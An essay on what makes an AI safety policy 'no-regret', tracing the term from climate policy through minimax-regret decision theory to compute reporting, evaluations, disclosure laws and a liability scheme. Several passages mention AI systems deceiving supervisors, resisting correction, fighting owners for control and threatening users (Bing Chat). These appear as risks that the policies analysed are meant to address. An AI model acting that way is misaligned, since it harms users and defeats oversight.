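# What counts as a genuinely no-regret AI safety policy

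## What a no-regret measure is

A no-regret measure leaves people better off than doing nothing in every scenario considered, including the one where the hazard never occurs. The phrase entered climate policy around 1990, and governments and researchers have since applied it to energy standards, flood drains and building codes. Advocates of AI regulation now apply it, or the weaker term "low-regret", to rules that make AI companies report large training runs, test their models for dangerous abilities and disclose accidents. They mean that these rules are worth having whatever one believes about the risks of AI.

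To be no-regret, a policy would have to do some good even in a world where advanced AI turns out to be harmless, and no net harm in any of the more dangerous worlds. This condition is demanding, and people who use the label have often meant a weaker one since the phrase was coined.

### From emission cuts to flood drains

In February 1989 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, told a working group of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, that governments should start with "prudent steps that are already justified on grounds other than climate change", such as energy efficiency, reforestation and cuts in the gases that damage the ozone layer. Hecht and Tirpak, who both worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency, write in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995) that "no regrets" became a principle of the George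 H. W. Bush administration in the climate treaty talks, along with a preference for voluntary action and non-binding targets. The administration thought the science was uncertain, and a policy that was useful for other reasons could be justified without settling it.

The IPCC's 1995 *Summary for Policymakers* on the economics of climate change defines a no-regrets measure as one whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and less local pollution, equal or exceed its cost to society, without counting any benefit from slowing climate change. The panel reported agreement that energy efficiency could rise by perhaps 10 to 30% above its existing trend over two to three decades at no net cost, or at a profit.

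Many economists doubted this, because if efficient motors and better insulation paid for themselves, owners should already have bought them. According to *No Regrets Options*, a passage in the IPCC's 2001 assessment, the claim presupposes that some market or institution is failing, for instance because buyers lack information, and that government can correct the failure for less than the correction is worth. Models that assume an efficient economy therefore rule out free emission cuts from the start, while engineering studies of real buildings and factories tend to find many. According to the same passage, most costing studies had left out some of the side effects and implementation costs. *Energy efficiency*, a study for the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, looked for evidence that private companies could save energy and money at once, and found very little research either way. Anyone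 who says that an AI safety rule pays for itself likewise needs to explain why companies have not adopted the practice on their own.

More than one political camp used the label. The Bush administration treated no-regrets measures as the limit of what it would do. Parker and Blodgett (2008), in *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy*, describe its 1992 climate plan as a collection of existing and planned programmes that expressly declined to recommend any more. The plan projected that emissions in 2000 would be 1.4 to 6% above their 1990 level, but they were 14.3% above it. The IPCC treated no-regrets measures as a minimum, and argued that risk aversion and the chance of serious damage justified going further. *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applied the phrase to deregulation, arguing that removing government interventions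 in energy markets would bring gains "whether or not climate change is a serious threat".

In the 2000s researchers extended the phrase to adaptation, meaning preparation for a changed climate. An emission cut that pays for itself does so through cheaper energy, while a storm drain pays for itself by reducing damage from floods that would happen even without climate change. In *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008), Stéphane Hallegatte, then at the French research centre CIRED, listed no-regret strategies first among five ways of coping with uncertain forecasts. He defined them as strategies that bring benefits even without climate change, and listed reversible choices and cheap safety margins as separate categories.

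Heltberg, Siegel and Jorgensen (2009), in *Addressing Human Vulnerability to Climate Change*, define the term more strictly, requiring "net social benefits under all future scenarios of climate change" (quoted in Preston, Mustelin and Maloney, *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide*). The *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's 2012 report on extreme events later used "low-regrets" for measures that bring benefits under the current climate and a range of future ones. Its long list of candidates includes early warning systems, building codes, sanitation, drainage, land-use planning and better education.

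By this time the label had become common. Preston and colleagues searched adaptation literature from 2003 to 2012 and found 108 documents with language of this kind, of which 71 endorsed the approach and 3 criticised it. They complain that writers used the term in different senses and were vague about whose regret they meant. A set of slides by Hallegatte (2010), *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*, gives better building norms as an example of a no-regret strategy. According to the slides, stricter norms in Paris would lower energy use and protect residents in heat waves, but would also raise construction costs and rents and make it harder for poorer households to find a home. It matters whose regret is meant because a measure can benefit a city overall in every scenario and still leave some tenants worse off each time.

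### Three meanings

Someone who calls a measure "no-regret" may be making any of three claims.

In the oldest sense, which the IPCC used in 1995, a no-regret measure is worth doing even if the hazard never comes. A household that fears a fuel shortage insulates its loft, and lower bills cover the cost even if no shortage happens. This test considers only the scenario without the hazard, so a measure can pass and still backfire when the hazard arrives. An inflatable ring makes a day in shallow water more fun, but it may tempt a weak swimmer out too deep. Researchers use "false security" for the tendency to take more risk because a protective measure exists, and "maladaptation" for a response to a hazard that increases vulnerability. Dilling, Daly and colleagues (2015) make this objection in *The dynamics of vulnerability*, arguing that preparation for today's weather, which some planners call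 "no regrets", can sometimes leave people more vulnerable as society and the climate change around them.

A stricter claim is that the measure beats doing nothing in every scenario. Clearing a blocked gutter, for example, is better than leaving it blocked whatever the forecast, because it keeps the walls dry in ordinary rain and the cellar dry in a cloudburst. Heltberg and colleagues define the term this way, and a policy must meet this definition to be no-regret "whatever you believe about AI risk". A single credible scenario with a net loss disproves the claim, so the result depends on which scenarios the analyst lists, and a measure's supporters have an interest in keeping the list short. The claim also compares the measure only with doing nothing, not with what else the money and political effort could have achieved. This is one reason Preston and colleagues find it hard to think of options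 that are truly no-regret.

The remaining claim is that the measure is never far worse than the best choice. A traveller who is unsure whether a trip will go ahead buys a refundable ticket with a small cancellation fee. A cheaper non-refundable ticket would have been slightly better if the trip happens, and buying nothing would have been slightly better if it is cancelled, since the traveller then pays the fee. The refundable ticket is close to the best choice in both cases, even though it doesn't beat doing nothing in both. Regret is decision theorists' term for the gap, in a given scenario, between the result of the chosen option and the result of the best option on the list. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest.

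Hallegatte's slides describe a real dilemma of this type. A planner in Paris must prepare for a climate like Bordeaux's or one like Cordoba's before knowing which is coming. Preparing for Bordeaux's climate means little more than providing air conditioning for vulnerable people, but if Cordoba's heat arrives, the city faces large impacts, costly retrofitting and lock-in, where an early choice is costly to reverse. Preparing for Cordoba's climate means redesigning streets and buildings, and much of that investment is unnecessary if only Bordeaux's climate arrives. The planner could regret either choice, but the regrets differ in size. In 2001 the IPCC noted that a broader definition of "no regrets" could exclude policies that block even better outcomes later, and added that the literature on emission cuts had not adopted this definition.

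Two related labels, "low-regret" and "win-win", blur these claims. A low-regret measure may lose a little in some scenarios but never much. For example, if a house never burns, its owner loses only the price of the smoke alarm. But a cheap measure can still lead to large regret. A bucket of sand costs almost nothing, yet in a serious kitchen fire the owner would deeply regret not having bought an extinguisher instead. A "win-win" measure serves two goals at once, as cycling to work saves the fare and improves fitness. Serving two goals doesn't guarantee that the benefits exceed the costs or persist across scenarios.

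Computer scientists use "no-regret" in another sense. In online learning, an algorithm chooses repeatedly and sees the result each time. Its regret after *T* rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice it could have repeated throughout. The algorithm is no-regret if its regret divided by *T* shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. This guarantee depends on many rounds of feedback, so it doesn't apply to a government that chooses an AI law once or a few times.

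### The AI policies that carry the label

A compute reporting rule requires a company to tell the government when it trains an AI model using more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, and a FLOP is a single step of arithmetic. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, explains in *Converging Risks* (2026) that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, depend on algorithms, data and computing power. Computing power is the easiest of these to count, and a company can estimate it before training begins. A threshold therefore lets officials find the models that may need attention before anyone has tested them. It is less clear how the reports would be useful if those models prove harmless.

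An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In this debate, the tests mainly cover dangerous abilities, such as helping a user produce a pathogen or break into a computer network, and dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. Developers run many of these tests themselves. In the United States, a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a test may measure something narrower than its name suggests. For example, a high score on virology questions does not necessarily show that a model can help someone carry out harmful laboratory work. Evaluations are also useful outside the catastrophic scenarios, since a hospital or a bank wants to know what a model does reliably.

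Incident reporting and public disclosure usually appear together in legislation. Reporting rules require a company to notify an authority when something goes wrong, for example when an intruder steals a model or a system acts outside its instructions, while disclosure rules require it to publish information such as its safety plans or test results. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires both. The argument for calling these measures no-regret is that small failures already happen, and people can learn from them whether or not a large one follows.

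Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever caused it. The Federation of American Scientists' examples include stronger cyber resilience, public health plans and crisis communication protocols, but it cautions that resilience should not excuse risks that someone could have prevented upstream. It also wants agencies to have enough technical expertise to check claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies that make them. Resilience spending is the most similar to classic climate adaptation, because a hospital that can absorb a sudden surge of patients is useful in any bad winter. It also requires far more public money than a reporting form does.

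### Worldviews about AI risk

A worldview about AI risk is a connected set of beliefs about how fast AI will advance, what could go wrong and what governments can do about it. Analysts can test an AI policy against different worldviews, much as engineers test a plan for a drain or a sea wall against different climate scenarios. A policy is no-regret in the strict sense only if it beats doing nothing under each worldview.

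In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described AI as a "normal technology", an ordinary one that spreads slowly. The usual comparison is electricity, which raised productivity only after factories had reorganised around it. On this view, AI's effects may be very large, but they arrive over decades and through institutions that have time to adjust. The dangers come from clumsy adoption, such as people trusting a system that is convincing but too unreliable to depend on. A more sceptical camp, which the Federation of American Scientists calls "mirage", thinks AI is overhyped and worries about fraud, wasted investment and distracted policymakers. The think tank gives this camp little weight in the rest of its analysis, which is reasonable in a study of global risk. Anyone who claims a policy is no-regret has to give it more weight, because "mirage" is the closest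 thing in the AI debate to the scenario where the feared hazard never comes.

Others expect serious misuse soon. They think people will do the harm, with AI reducing the skill and effort needed to mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. This belief is compatible with seeing AI as a normal technology, and the Federation of American Scientists lists the spread of capabilities to less sophisticated actors among the risks under that view. The misuse worldview differs in expecting the harm soon and in focusing on a few capabilities that could do great damage if misused.

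Another group fears loss of control within years. In this worldview, AI systems could pursue aims their developers did not intend and resist correction, with outcomes as bad as human extinction. The meanings of "no-regret" differ most here. A reporting rule might well be better than nothing and still leave enormous regret, because policymakers could have chosen a much stronger measure.

Finally, some people regard overregulation as the larger danger. They expect AI to bring great benefits in medicine, science and economic growth, so they think delay also harms people. They also fear that compliance costs will entrench the biggest companies, that governments will abuse new powers over computing, or that rival countries will pull ahead. The Competitive Enterprise Institute makes a similar argument about climate, treating intervention as the damaging mistake. Someone who holds this view can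 accept that one report or one test is a very small burden and still count it as a loss if it makes heavier rules more likely.

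## How regret is measured when people disagree about the risk

A sceptic about AI risk might put the odds of a catastrophe at one in a thousand, while a pessimist puts the odds of the same catastrophe at one in three. A government that answers to both can't easily base a policy on a single probability. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage described a way to choose without probabilities, which decision theorists now call minimax regret.

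Let *V(a, s)* be the net benefit of option *a* in scenario *s*. The regret of that option in that scenario is

*R(a, s)* = (max over *b* of *V(b, s)*) − *V(a, s)*

where *b* runs over every option on the list. Regret is zero if the choice was the best available and positive otherwise. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes the minimax-regret choice, the option whose largest regret is smallest, as uniformly nearest to optimal.

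The policy label "no-regret" fits this formula poorly. In the strict sense, a no-regret measure beats doing nothing in every scenario, which decision theorists call dominance. Manski says it is almost universally accepted that people should not choose a dominated option, and applying this principle requires no probabilities. The label is appealing because if a reporting rule dominates doing nothing, the sceptic and the pessimist can both support it without agreeing on the risk. But regret measures the distance to the best option, and a measure that beats doing nothing can still fall far short of the best.

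### An invented example

Suppose a government has three options and faces three possible worlds. The numbers are invented and stand for net benefits to society on a common scale.

| Option | Low-risk world | Serious-misuse world | Severe-risk world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −20 | −100 | 60 |
| Reporting rule | −1 | −12 | −90 | 50 |
| Strict limits | −30 | −15 | −40 | 30 |

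In the low-risk world, doing nothing is best, at 0, so strict limits have a regret of 30. In the misuse world, the reporting rule is best, at −12. In the severe world, strict limits are best, at −40, so doing nothing has a regret of 60 and the reporting rule has a regret of 50. Minimax regret therefore selects strict limits, whose largest regret is 30.

The reporting rule's largest regret, measured against the best policy in each world, is 50, even though the rule looks excellent next to doing nothing. It does worse than doing nothing by 1 in the low-risk world and better by 8 or 10 in the others. On that comparison, the loss of 1 means it is not strictly no-regret, but most people would call it low-regret.

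If strict limits are unavailable, perhaps because no legislature would pass them, the best available result in the severe world becomes −90, from the reporting rule itself. The rule's largest regret then falls from 50 to 1, and the largest regret of doing nothing falls from 60 to 10, even though the rule's effects are the same as before. An advocate who compares the rule with doing nothing can call it low-regret, while someone who thinks strict limits were achievable can call it a serious mistake. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about which alternatives were available.

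### Expected value and robust decisions

Expected value is the standard alternative. The planner multiplies each result by the probability of its scenario, adds up the products and picks the option with the highest total. Each option in the example wins for somebody:

| Chances of low-risk, misuse and severe worlds | Do nothing | Reporting rule | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 4%, 1% | −1.8 | −2.3 | −29.5 |
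| 70%, 20%, 10% | −14.0 | −12.1 | −28.0 |
| 30%, 20%, 50% | −54.0 | −47.7 | −32.0 |

Someone with the probabilities in the first row should reject even the cheap reporting rule, because the harms it would reduce are too unlikely to justify its cost. If the misuse world has a 20% chance, strict limits have the highest expected value only when the chance of the severe world exceeds about 30%. So a planner who uses minimax regret here chooses the pessimist's policy without having to accept the pessimist's probabilities.

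Minimax regret is still less pessimistic than planning only for the worst outcome. Suppose strict limits barely helped in the severe world, with a result of −89 instead of −40. A planner who looked only at worst outcomes would still choose them, because −89 is better than −90, and would accept a loss of 30 in the low-risk world to gain that one point. A planner using minimax regret would choose the reporting rule by a wide margin, since its largest regret would be only 1. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) say a main reason to prefer regret to worst-case cost is that regret gives more weight to scenarios where the choice makes a real difference.

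Robert Lempert and colleagues developed Robust Decision Making at the research organisation RAND. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) argues that searching for better predictions can be counterproductive, and presents the method as a way to make better decisions without them. Analysts use computer models to test a proposed policy across many plausible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy, often by adding steps that depend on what happens later. They want a policy that does acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best policy in any of them.

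In the invented example, the method would show that the reporting rule fails in the severe world and strict limits fail in the low-risk one. An analyst might then propose a reporting rule with a standing power to impose strict limits if the reports reveal danger. Suppose this policy's results are −2, −13 and −55. It is never the best option, but its largest regret is 15, half that of strict limits. The −55 depends on the government using the power reasonably promptly. If the government never uses it, the result in the severe world is about as bad as under the reporting rule alone.

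"Acceptable" also needs a definition. Philosophers call the aim of doing well enough across many futures "robust satisficing". In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether this aim is plausible only because people tacitly assign probabilities to those futures. For example, a policy may look good because it succeeds in 90% of the modelled futures, most of which are mild, but that figure is informative only if the mix of futures roughly reflects their likelihood.

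### Who writes the list

Deleting an option changes the regrets of the others, and adding one can change the decision even if nobody would choose the addition. For example, suppose the original three options are joined by a crash programme against misuse that is worth +40 in the misuse world but −100 in the low-risk world and −150 in the severe one. Its largest regret is 110, so the planner would not choose it. But it has the best payoff in the misuse world, which raises the regret of strict limits there to 55 and that of the reporting rule to 52. The planner therefore switches from strict limits to the reporting rule.

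In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called this defect very serious because an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) also treats it as a convincing reason to reject minimax regret as a rule for rational choice under ignorance. Manski objects that Chernoff gave no argument beyond his own intuition, and that the effect on welfare is what counts. When minimax regret gives a single answer, no other option on the list dominates it, so the planner has not passed up a sure improvement. Manski also cites Amartya Sen's view that such consistency conditions can't be judged outside the context of the decision.

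Manski's defence works if the planner's list of options is honest, but in politics the people who draw up the list often care about the result. Anderson and Zachary warn that companies competing for public projects could exploit the rule by submitting artificial options. They prove that any option that is strictly the cheapest in at least one scenario can be made the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable decoy. Their concern is practical, since Britain's National Grid uses a version of the rule, called "least worst regret", to decide which power-line projects to start.

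One safeguard is to scrutinise any option that is strictly best in some scenario, because only such options can change the regret of the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) bases its version of minimax regret on a similar condition, that adding options that are never strictly best must not change the choice among the existing ones. However, Anderson and Zachary show that if a smoothly varying rule based on regrets ignores irrelevant options altogether, it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A government that wants its decision to be fully independent of the list of options therefore has to bring back the probabilities it hoped to avoid.

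The list of scenarios matters just as much. If the severe world is removed from the example, the reporting rule becomes the best choice, with a largest regret of 1. Leaving out a scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, but is much less visible. Even a long list may help less than expected. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner sets a single quantity on a continuous scale, such as the height of a sea wall, at most two scenarios determine the answer if costs are reasonably well-behaved. The same would apply to a compute threshold.

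A government may find that each of five AI rules is low-regret when assessed separately, but adopting all five may not be. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, two identical projects each cost 3 if one future arrives and save 4 if the other does. Considered alone, each project is worth doing, because its largest possible regret is 3, compared with 4 for leaving it out. When the two are considered together, the best plan is to do only one, because its largest possible regret is 4, compared with 6 for doing both.

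### When a modest rule displaces a stronger one

A modest law can use up the political will for a stronger one, or persuade people that the problem is under control. The figures so far leave out these effects. Suppose that in the severe world the government would respond more strongly without the reporting rule, and that the −100 for doing nothing already includes the 15 that this response is worth. If the rule prevents this response, its result falls from −90 to −105, which is worse than doing nothing.

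The reporting rule originally improved on doing nothing by 10 in the severe world, so the break-even displacement is 10. Strict limits are worth 60 more than doing nothing in that world, so a rule that made them about 17 percentage points less likely would lose its whole benefit there. How often modest laws have this effect is an empirical question.

Minimax regret can select a policy that backfires. If strict limits are not an option, the reporting rule has a largest regret of 5 after displacement, while doing nothing has a largest regret of 8 because of the misuse world. Minimax regret therefore still selects the rule, even though the rule now makes the worst outcome worse. Checking whether a policy can backfire requires comparing it with doing nothing in each world separately.

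### What waiting is worth

A government can also wait. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry from the same year showed that waiting has a value of its own when a decision can't be undone and better information is expected. Economists call this quasi-option value, or option value.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. If the government waits and the forest turns out to hold valuable genetic information, keeping it yields 320 and clearing it later yields 140. If the forest turns out to hold little, keeping it yields 60 and clearing it later still yields 140. A government that waits can therefore get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second. Promising today to keep the forest forever would yield only 60 in the second case, and clearing it today would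 give up the chance of 320. The OECD adds that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved.

Preserving a forest keeps both choices open, but regulation is harder because both action and delay can be irreversible. Companies can't recover the money they spend on compliance departments if the danger proves imaginary, and agencies rarely give up new powers, which favours waiting. The case for acting early is that nobody can recall a stolen model from every computer that holds a copy, and some of the feared harms would be permanent.

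Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, quantifies the same conflict in pollution policy. In his example, a policy that ends emissions of a pollutant costs $2 billion, which society can't recover. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years this figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours adopting the policy today, with a net gain of $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years and adopting it only if damage turns out to be high gains $0.087 billion more. When Pindyck halves the rate at which the pollutant decays, from 2% to 1% a year, the damage is harder to reverse, and acting at once becomes better than waiting by $0.162 billion.

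More uncertainty does not necessarily strengthen the case for acting early. When Pindyck widens the possible damage to either $0 or $40, with the average still at $20, the advantage of waiting rises to $0.506 billion, and waiting is better even with the slower decay. The chance that society will regret an early policy is still one half, but the regret is larger if the pollution turns out to do no damage. Society can still adopt the policy later if the damage is high. But his example assumes that damage grows in proportion to the pollutant, with no point beyond which a late response is useless. People who fear loss of control over AI expect such a point. The economist Charles Sims notes that sunk policy costs often have a larger effect than irreversible damage, and re-examines this result for an avoidable tipping point.

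Option value raises the standard for measures that are costly to undo. Guthrie (2023), in *Simplified real options analysis for climate change adaptation*, calculates that expected benefits should be between 1.12 and 2.25 times costs before a planner commits to an adaptation project, depending on how fast and how erratically the benefits change. In one simulated project, benefits exceeded costs from the start, but the best time to invest came about 25 years later. A cheap reporting rule that expires unless lawmakers renew it needs a much smaller margin. It may also produce the information that makes waiting worthwhile, if officials can act on it.

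### Whether regret rules are too cautious

Critics object that minimax regret is extremely averse to ambiguity, giving too much weight to avoiding bad surprises when the odds are unknown. It counts a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance as heavily as one with an even chance. In the invented example, the planner would impose strict limits even if the severe world were almost impossible, accepting a loss of 30 in the world that would almost certainly occur. Anderson and Zachary themselves describe minimax rules as an extreme form of risk aversion.

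Defenders reply that an expected-value calculation needs probabilities that the parties to the AI debate don't share, so adopting one set of numbers decides the argument in favour of whoever supplied it. That is a fair objection, because their estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, but a planner can still use what the parties do agree on. Manski describes a compromise in which the planner sets upper and lower limits on the probabilities, then minimises the largest average regret within those limits. Suppose everyone accepts a 20% chance of the misuse world and a chance of between 1% and 20% for the severe one. The largest average regret is then 13.6 for doing nothing, 10.6 for the reporting rule and 24.3 for strict limits, so the planner chooses the reporting rule. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) takes a related approach, attaching weights to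 rival sets of probabilities instead of treating them all alike.

These compromises make the method less extreme, but people who disagree about the risk will then disagree about the limits and weights. A sceptic who puts the probability of the severe world at 0.1% would not accept a range that starts at 1%.

### A regret rule on the world's coasts

*Regret-based global coastal adaptation decision-making under sea level uncertainty* (Estevez, Feke and colleagues, 2026) tests in a model how a regret criterion changes policy choices. It divides the world's coasts into segments and simulates how each would prepare for rising seas under that criterion and under the usual one of minimising cost. Where the regret criterion changed a segment's strategy, it usually led to more adaptation, mainly by moving people and property off land at higher elevations than cost minimisation would. Simulated flood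 damage fell by 3 to 50%, while total adaptation costs remained comparable.

This is good evidence that planning for uncertainty need not be expensive when underprotection costs much more than overprotection. It is weaker evidence for AI policy, where nobody has comparable estimates of damage or of how much a given rule would reduce it. Estevez and colleagues also assumed that the strategy chosen for each coast would be carried out immediately, and they tested only a limited set of criteria.

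The assumption about timing could matter a great deal. *The economically optimal mix and timing of coastal adaptation in Europe* models planners who decide in several stages and can choose among protection, retreat and making buildings more resistant to floods. Its projection of Europe's annual flood damage in 2100 under high emissions is 5% of the figure from an earlier study, in which planners decided once and could choose only protection.

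## The case that many AI policies are low-regret

Careful advocates of AI regulation argue that a government can learn about AI, and prepare to act on what it learns, with so little burden that even people who doubt the danger should accept it. They rarely claim that their measures impose no burden at all. They add that ignorance does harm even if AI proves harmless, because a frightened government that knows little is likely to regulate badly.

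### Rules that produce evidence

Opponents of AI regulation often want governments to wait for evidence of harm. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that some rules give governments that evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence may justify postponing the ban, but it is a reason to require the labels sooner.

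Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process regulation, none of which depends on a view about which AI risks matter. For example, developers would register frontier models with the government, assess the risks, document their security measures and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. The law would protect employees who report violations. Casper and colleagues accept that a compute threshold is a poor measure of danger, so a registration rule will sometimes cover a company that lawmakers didn't intend to regulate. That company would have to do some unnecessary paperwork, a downside they call "practically negligible" next to the risks AI poses to society.

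This comparison assumes that the risks exist. If AI is harmless, filling in the forms is a small loss unless the information is still useful. It could be, because reports that show little danger give a government grounds to reject heavier rules, provided officials trust the reports.

Casper and colleagues also explain why companies don't document these dangers on their own. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products because an opponent could use the documents in court, so a company that investigates its own product can end up worse off than one that doesn't. After Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, although other developers could have learned from it. A duty that applies to every frontier developer makes it harder to profit from staying ignorant.

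The 15 goals are not equally burdensome, however. Registering a model takes little effort, but an independent risk assessment needs skilled staff, time and access to the model. Casper and colleagues also want courts to be able to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could cost a careless developer far more than preparing the documents. They point out that the biggest developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments, but that is less reassuring for a newcomer that hasn't.

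*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. It responded to a request for expert advice that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. The report argues that early measures based on thin evidence may prove unnecessary, but that waiting could leave society unprepared if AI's abilities suddenly jump. It therefore recommends policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, testing by outsiders and reports of harm after a model's release. It calls this approach "trust but verify" and does not endorse any particular bill.

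They support it with three historical examples. Researchers were warning about weak computer security in the 1970s, when computer networks served a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, and it compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its security flaws were very hard to remove. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while telling the public that the science was uncertain, and oil companies did much the same with their forecasts of global warming. Secrecy eventually hurt the tobacco companies too, because a 1998 legal settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

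These cases are good evidence that early disclosure is worthwhile when a hazard is real, but weak evidence that it is low-regret, because all three hazards turned out to be real. The hazards in the report's success stories (pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts) were also real. A fairer test would include an industry that had to disclose its risks and turned out to have no significant ones.

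Researchers on both sides of one dispute favour rules that produce evidence. Rishi Bommasani was also the first author of a 2024 article that demanded a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily, and Casper and colleagues criticised its recommendations as unworkably vague.

### Preparing to regulate without regulating yet

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) extend the argument from information to institutions. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI now while building the ability to regulate it well later. Their proposals include reporting rules, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, stronger security against theft, and legal definitions that agencies can update. They consider expert staff most important.

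Winter and Bullock say the strategy would place hardly any burden on AI companies. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the strategy's cost.

The published essay and LawAI's announcement of *Radical Optionality* (2026) list four assumptions. In a web preview of Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality*, there is a fifth:

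1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. It is deeply uncertain what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, and how best to govern it.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
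4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.
5. The benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance (preview only).

People who think AI is a mirage reject the first assumption. Those who see AI as a normal technology may also reject it, and could add that slow change leaves time to build capacity later. Pessimists who are confident that advanced AI will escape human control reject the second and fifth.

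Some libertarians reject the third. Winter and Bullock answer that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons, and that transformative AI might be as important militarily. This argument will persuade only libertarians who already think such AI is possible. Winter and Bullock suspect that many don't think so, and that the case for leaving AI to the market usually depends on doubting how capable it will become.

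Dropping the fifth assumption makes the strategy acceptable to more people, but only half of the strategy works without it. Someone who expects AI to do more harm than good can still want expert officials and good information, but has little reason to hold back on restrictions. In the published essay, Winter and Bullock defend holding back with a rough rule that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They invite people who want stricter rules to support the essay's modest measures and keep campaigning for more, which is sensible as long as the modest measures don't make stronger ones less likely.

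In a later article, Bullock (2026) writes that the strategy beats the status quo "under most worldviews", a weaker claim than the strict definition of no-regret requires. He doesn't try to convince people who are certain that predictions of advanced AI are hype. He admits that new powers might be abused, though he expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public demands action.

The amount of money is harder to defend. Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount" on keeping their options open, but they concede that the measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off. Society would then lose most of what it had spent, whether companies or taxpayers had paid, and a measure that can lose an almost unlimited amount is not low-regret.

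Their justification is that even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would repay the cost many times over. This expected-value argument depends on a probability that sceptics don't accept. If a $10 billion programme has a 5% chance of helping, it is worth funding only if the benefit would exceed $200 billion. For someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000, the benefit would have to exceed $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. A reporting rule and a small team of experts cost so little that they can be justified without this kind of argument.

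### Liability that rises with the danger

The economist Robin Hanson is less worried than many about a near-term AI catastrophe, but he doesn't want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. In *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he looks for a policy with large benefits if the risk is high and low costs if the risk is low, which is close to the definition of a low-regret measure.

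"Foom" is a scenario where an AI system improves itself very quickly, acquires different goals without its owners noticing or acting, and then takes control. Many things must go wrong together for this to happen, so Hanson expects many more near misses than catastrophes. One near miss would be a system that tries to deceive its owners and fails. If near misses are expensive, owners will work to prevent them, and he thinks those precautions would also make the catastrophe less likely.

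He proposes strict liability for certain harms caused by AI, so that an owner pays even after taking reasonable care, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers do. Owners would have to carry insurance, and would owe damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*

where *H* is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose *M*, which is above zero, and *F*, which is above one. *N* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide scope of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, a large change in values, fighting the owner for control and stealing other people's property. Suppose *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2. An accident that does $1 million of harm then costs the owner $2 million if none of the conditions contributed, $16 million if three did and $512 million if all eight did.

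People can support this rule without agreeing on the probability of foom, because the largest penalties apply only if the dangerous behaviour occurs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, said he could see it helping if it were enforced worldwide. Few AI policies have interested both a sceptic and such a pessimist.

The scheme would cost ordinary businesses more now than when Hanson proposed it. Companies now sell AI agents that handle a wide range of tasks, so two of the eight conditions could contribute to an everyday accident. With *F* at 2, those two conditions alone would multiply the damages by four. The scheme also does little good if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself, since no court would be left to award damages. Hanson hopes that people who accept the formula can argue only about *M* and *F*, but a pessimist would presumably want a much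 higher *F* than a sceptic.

### Twenty-three recommendations

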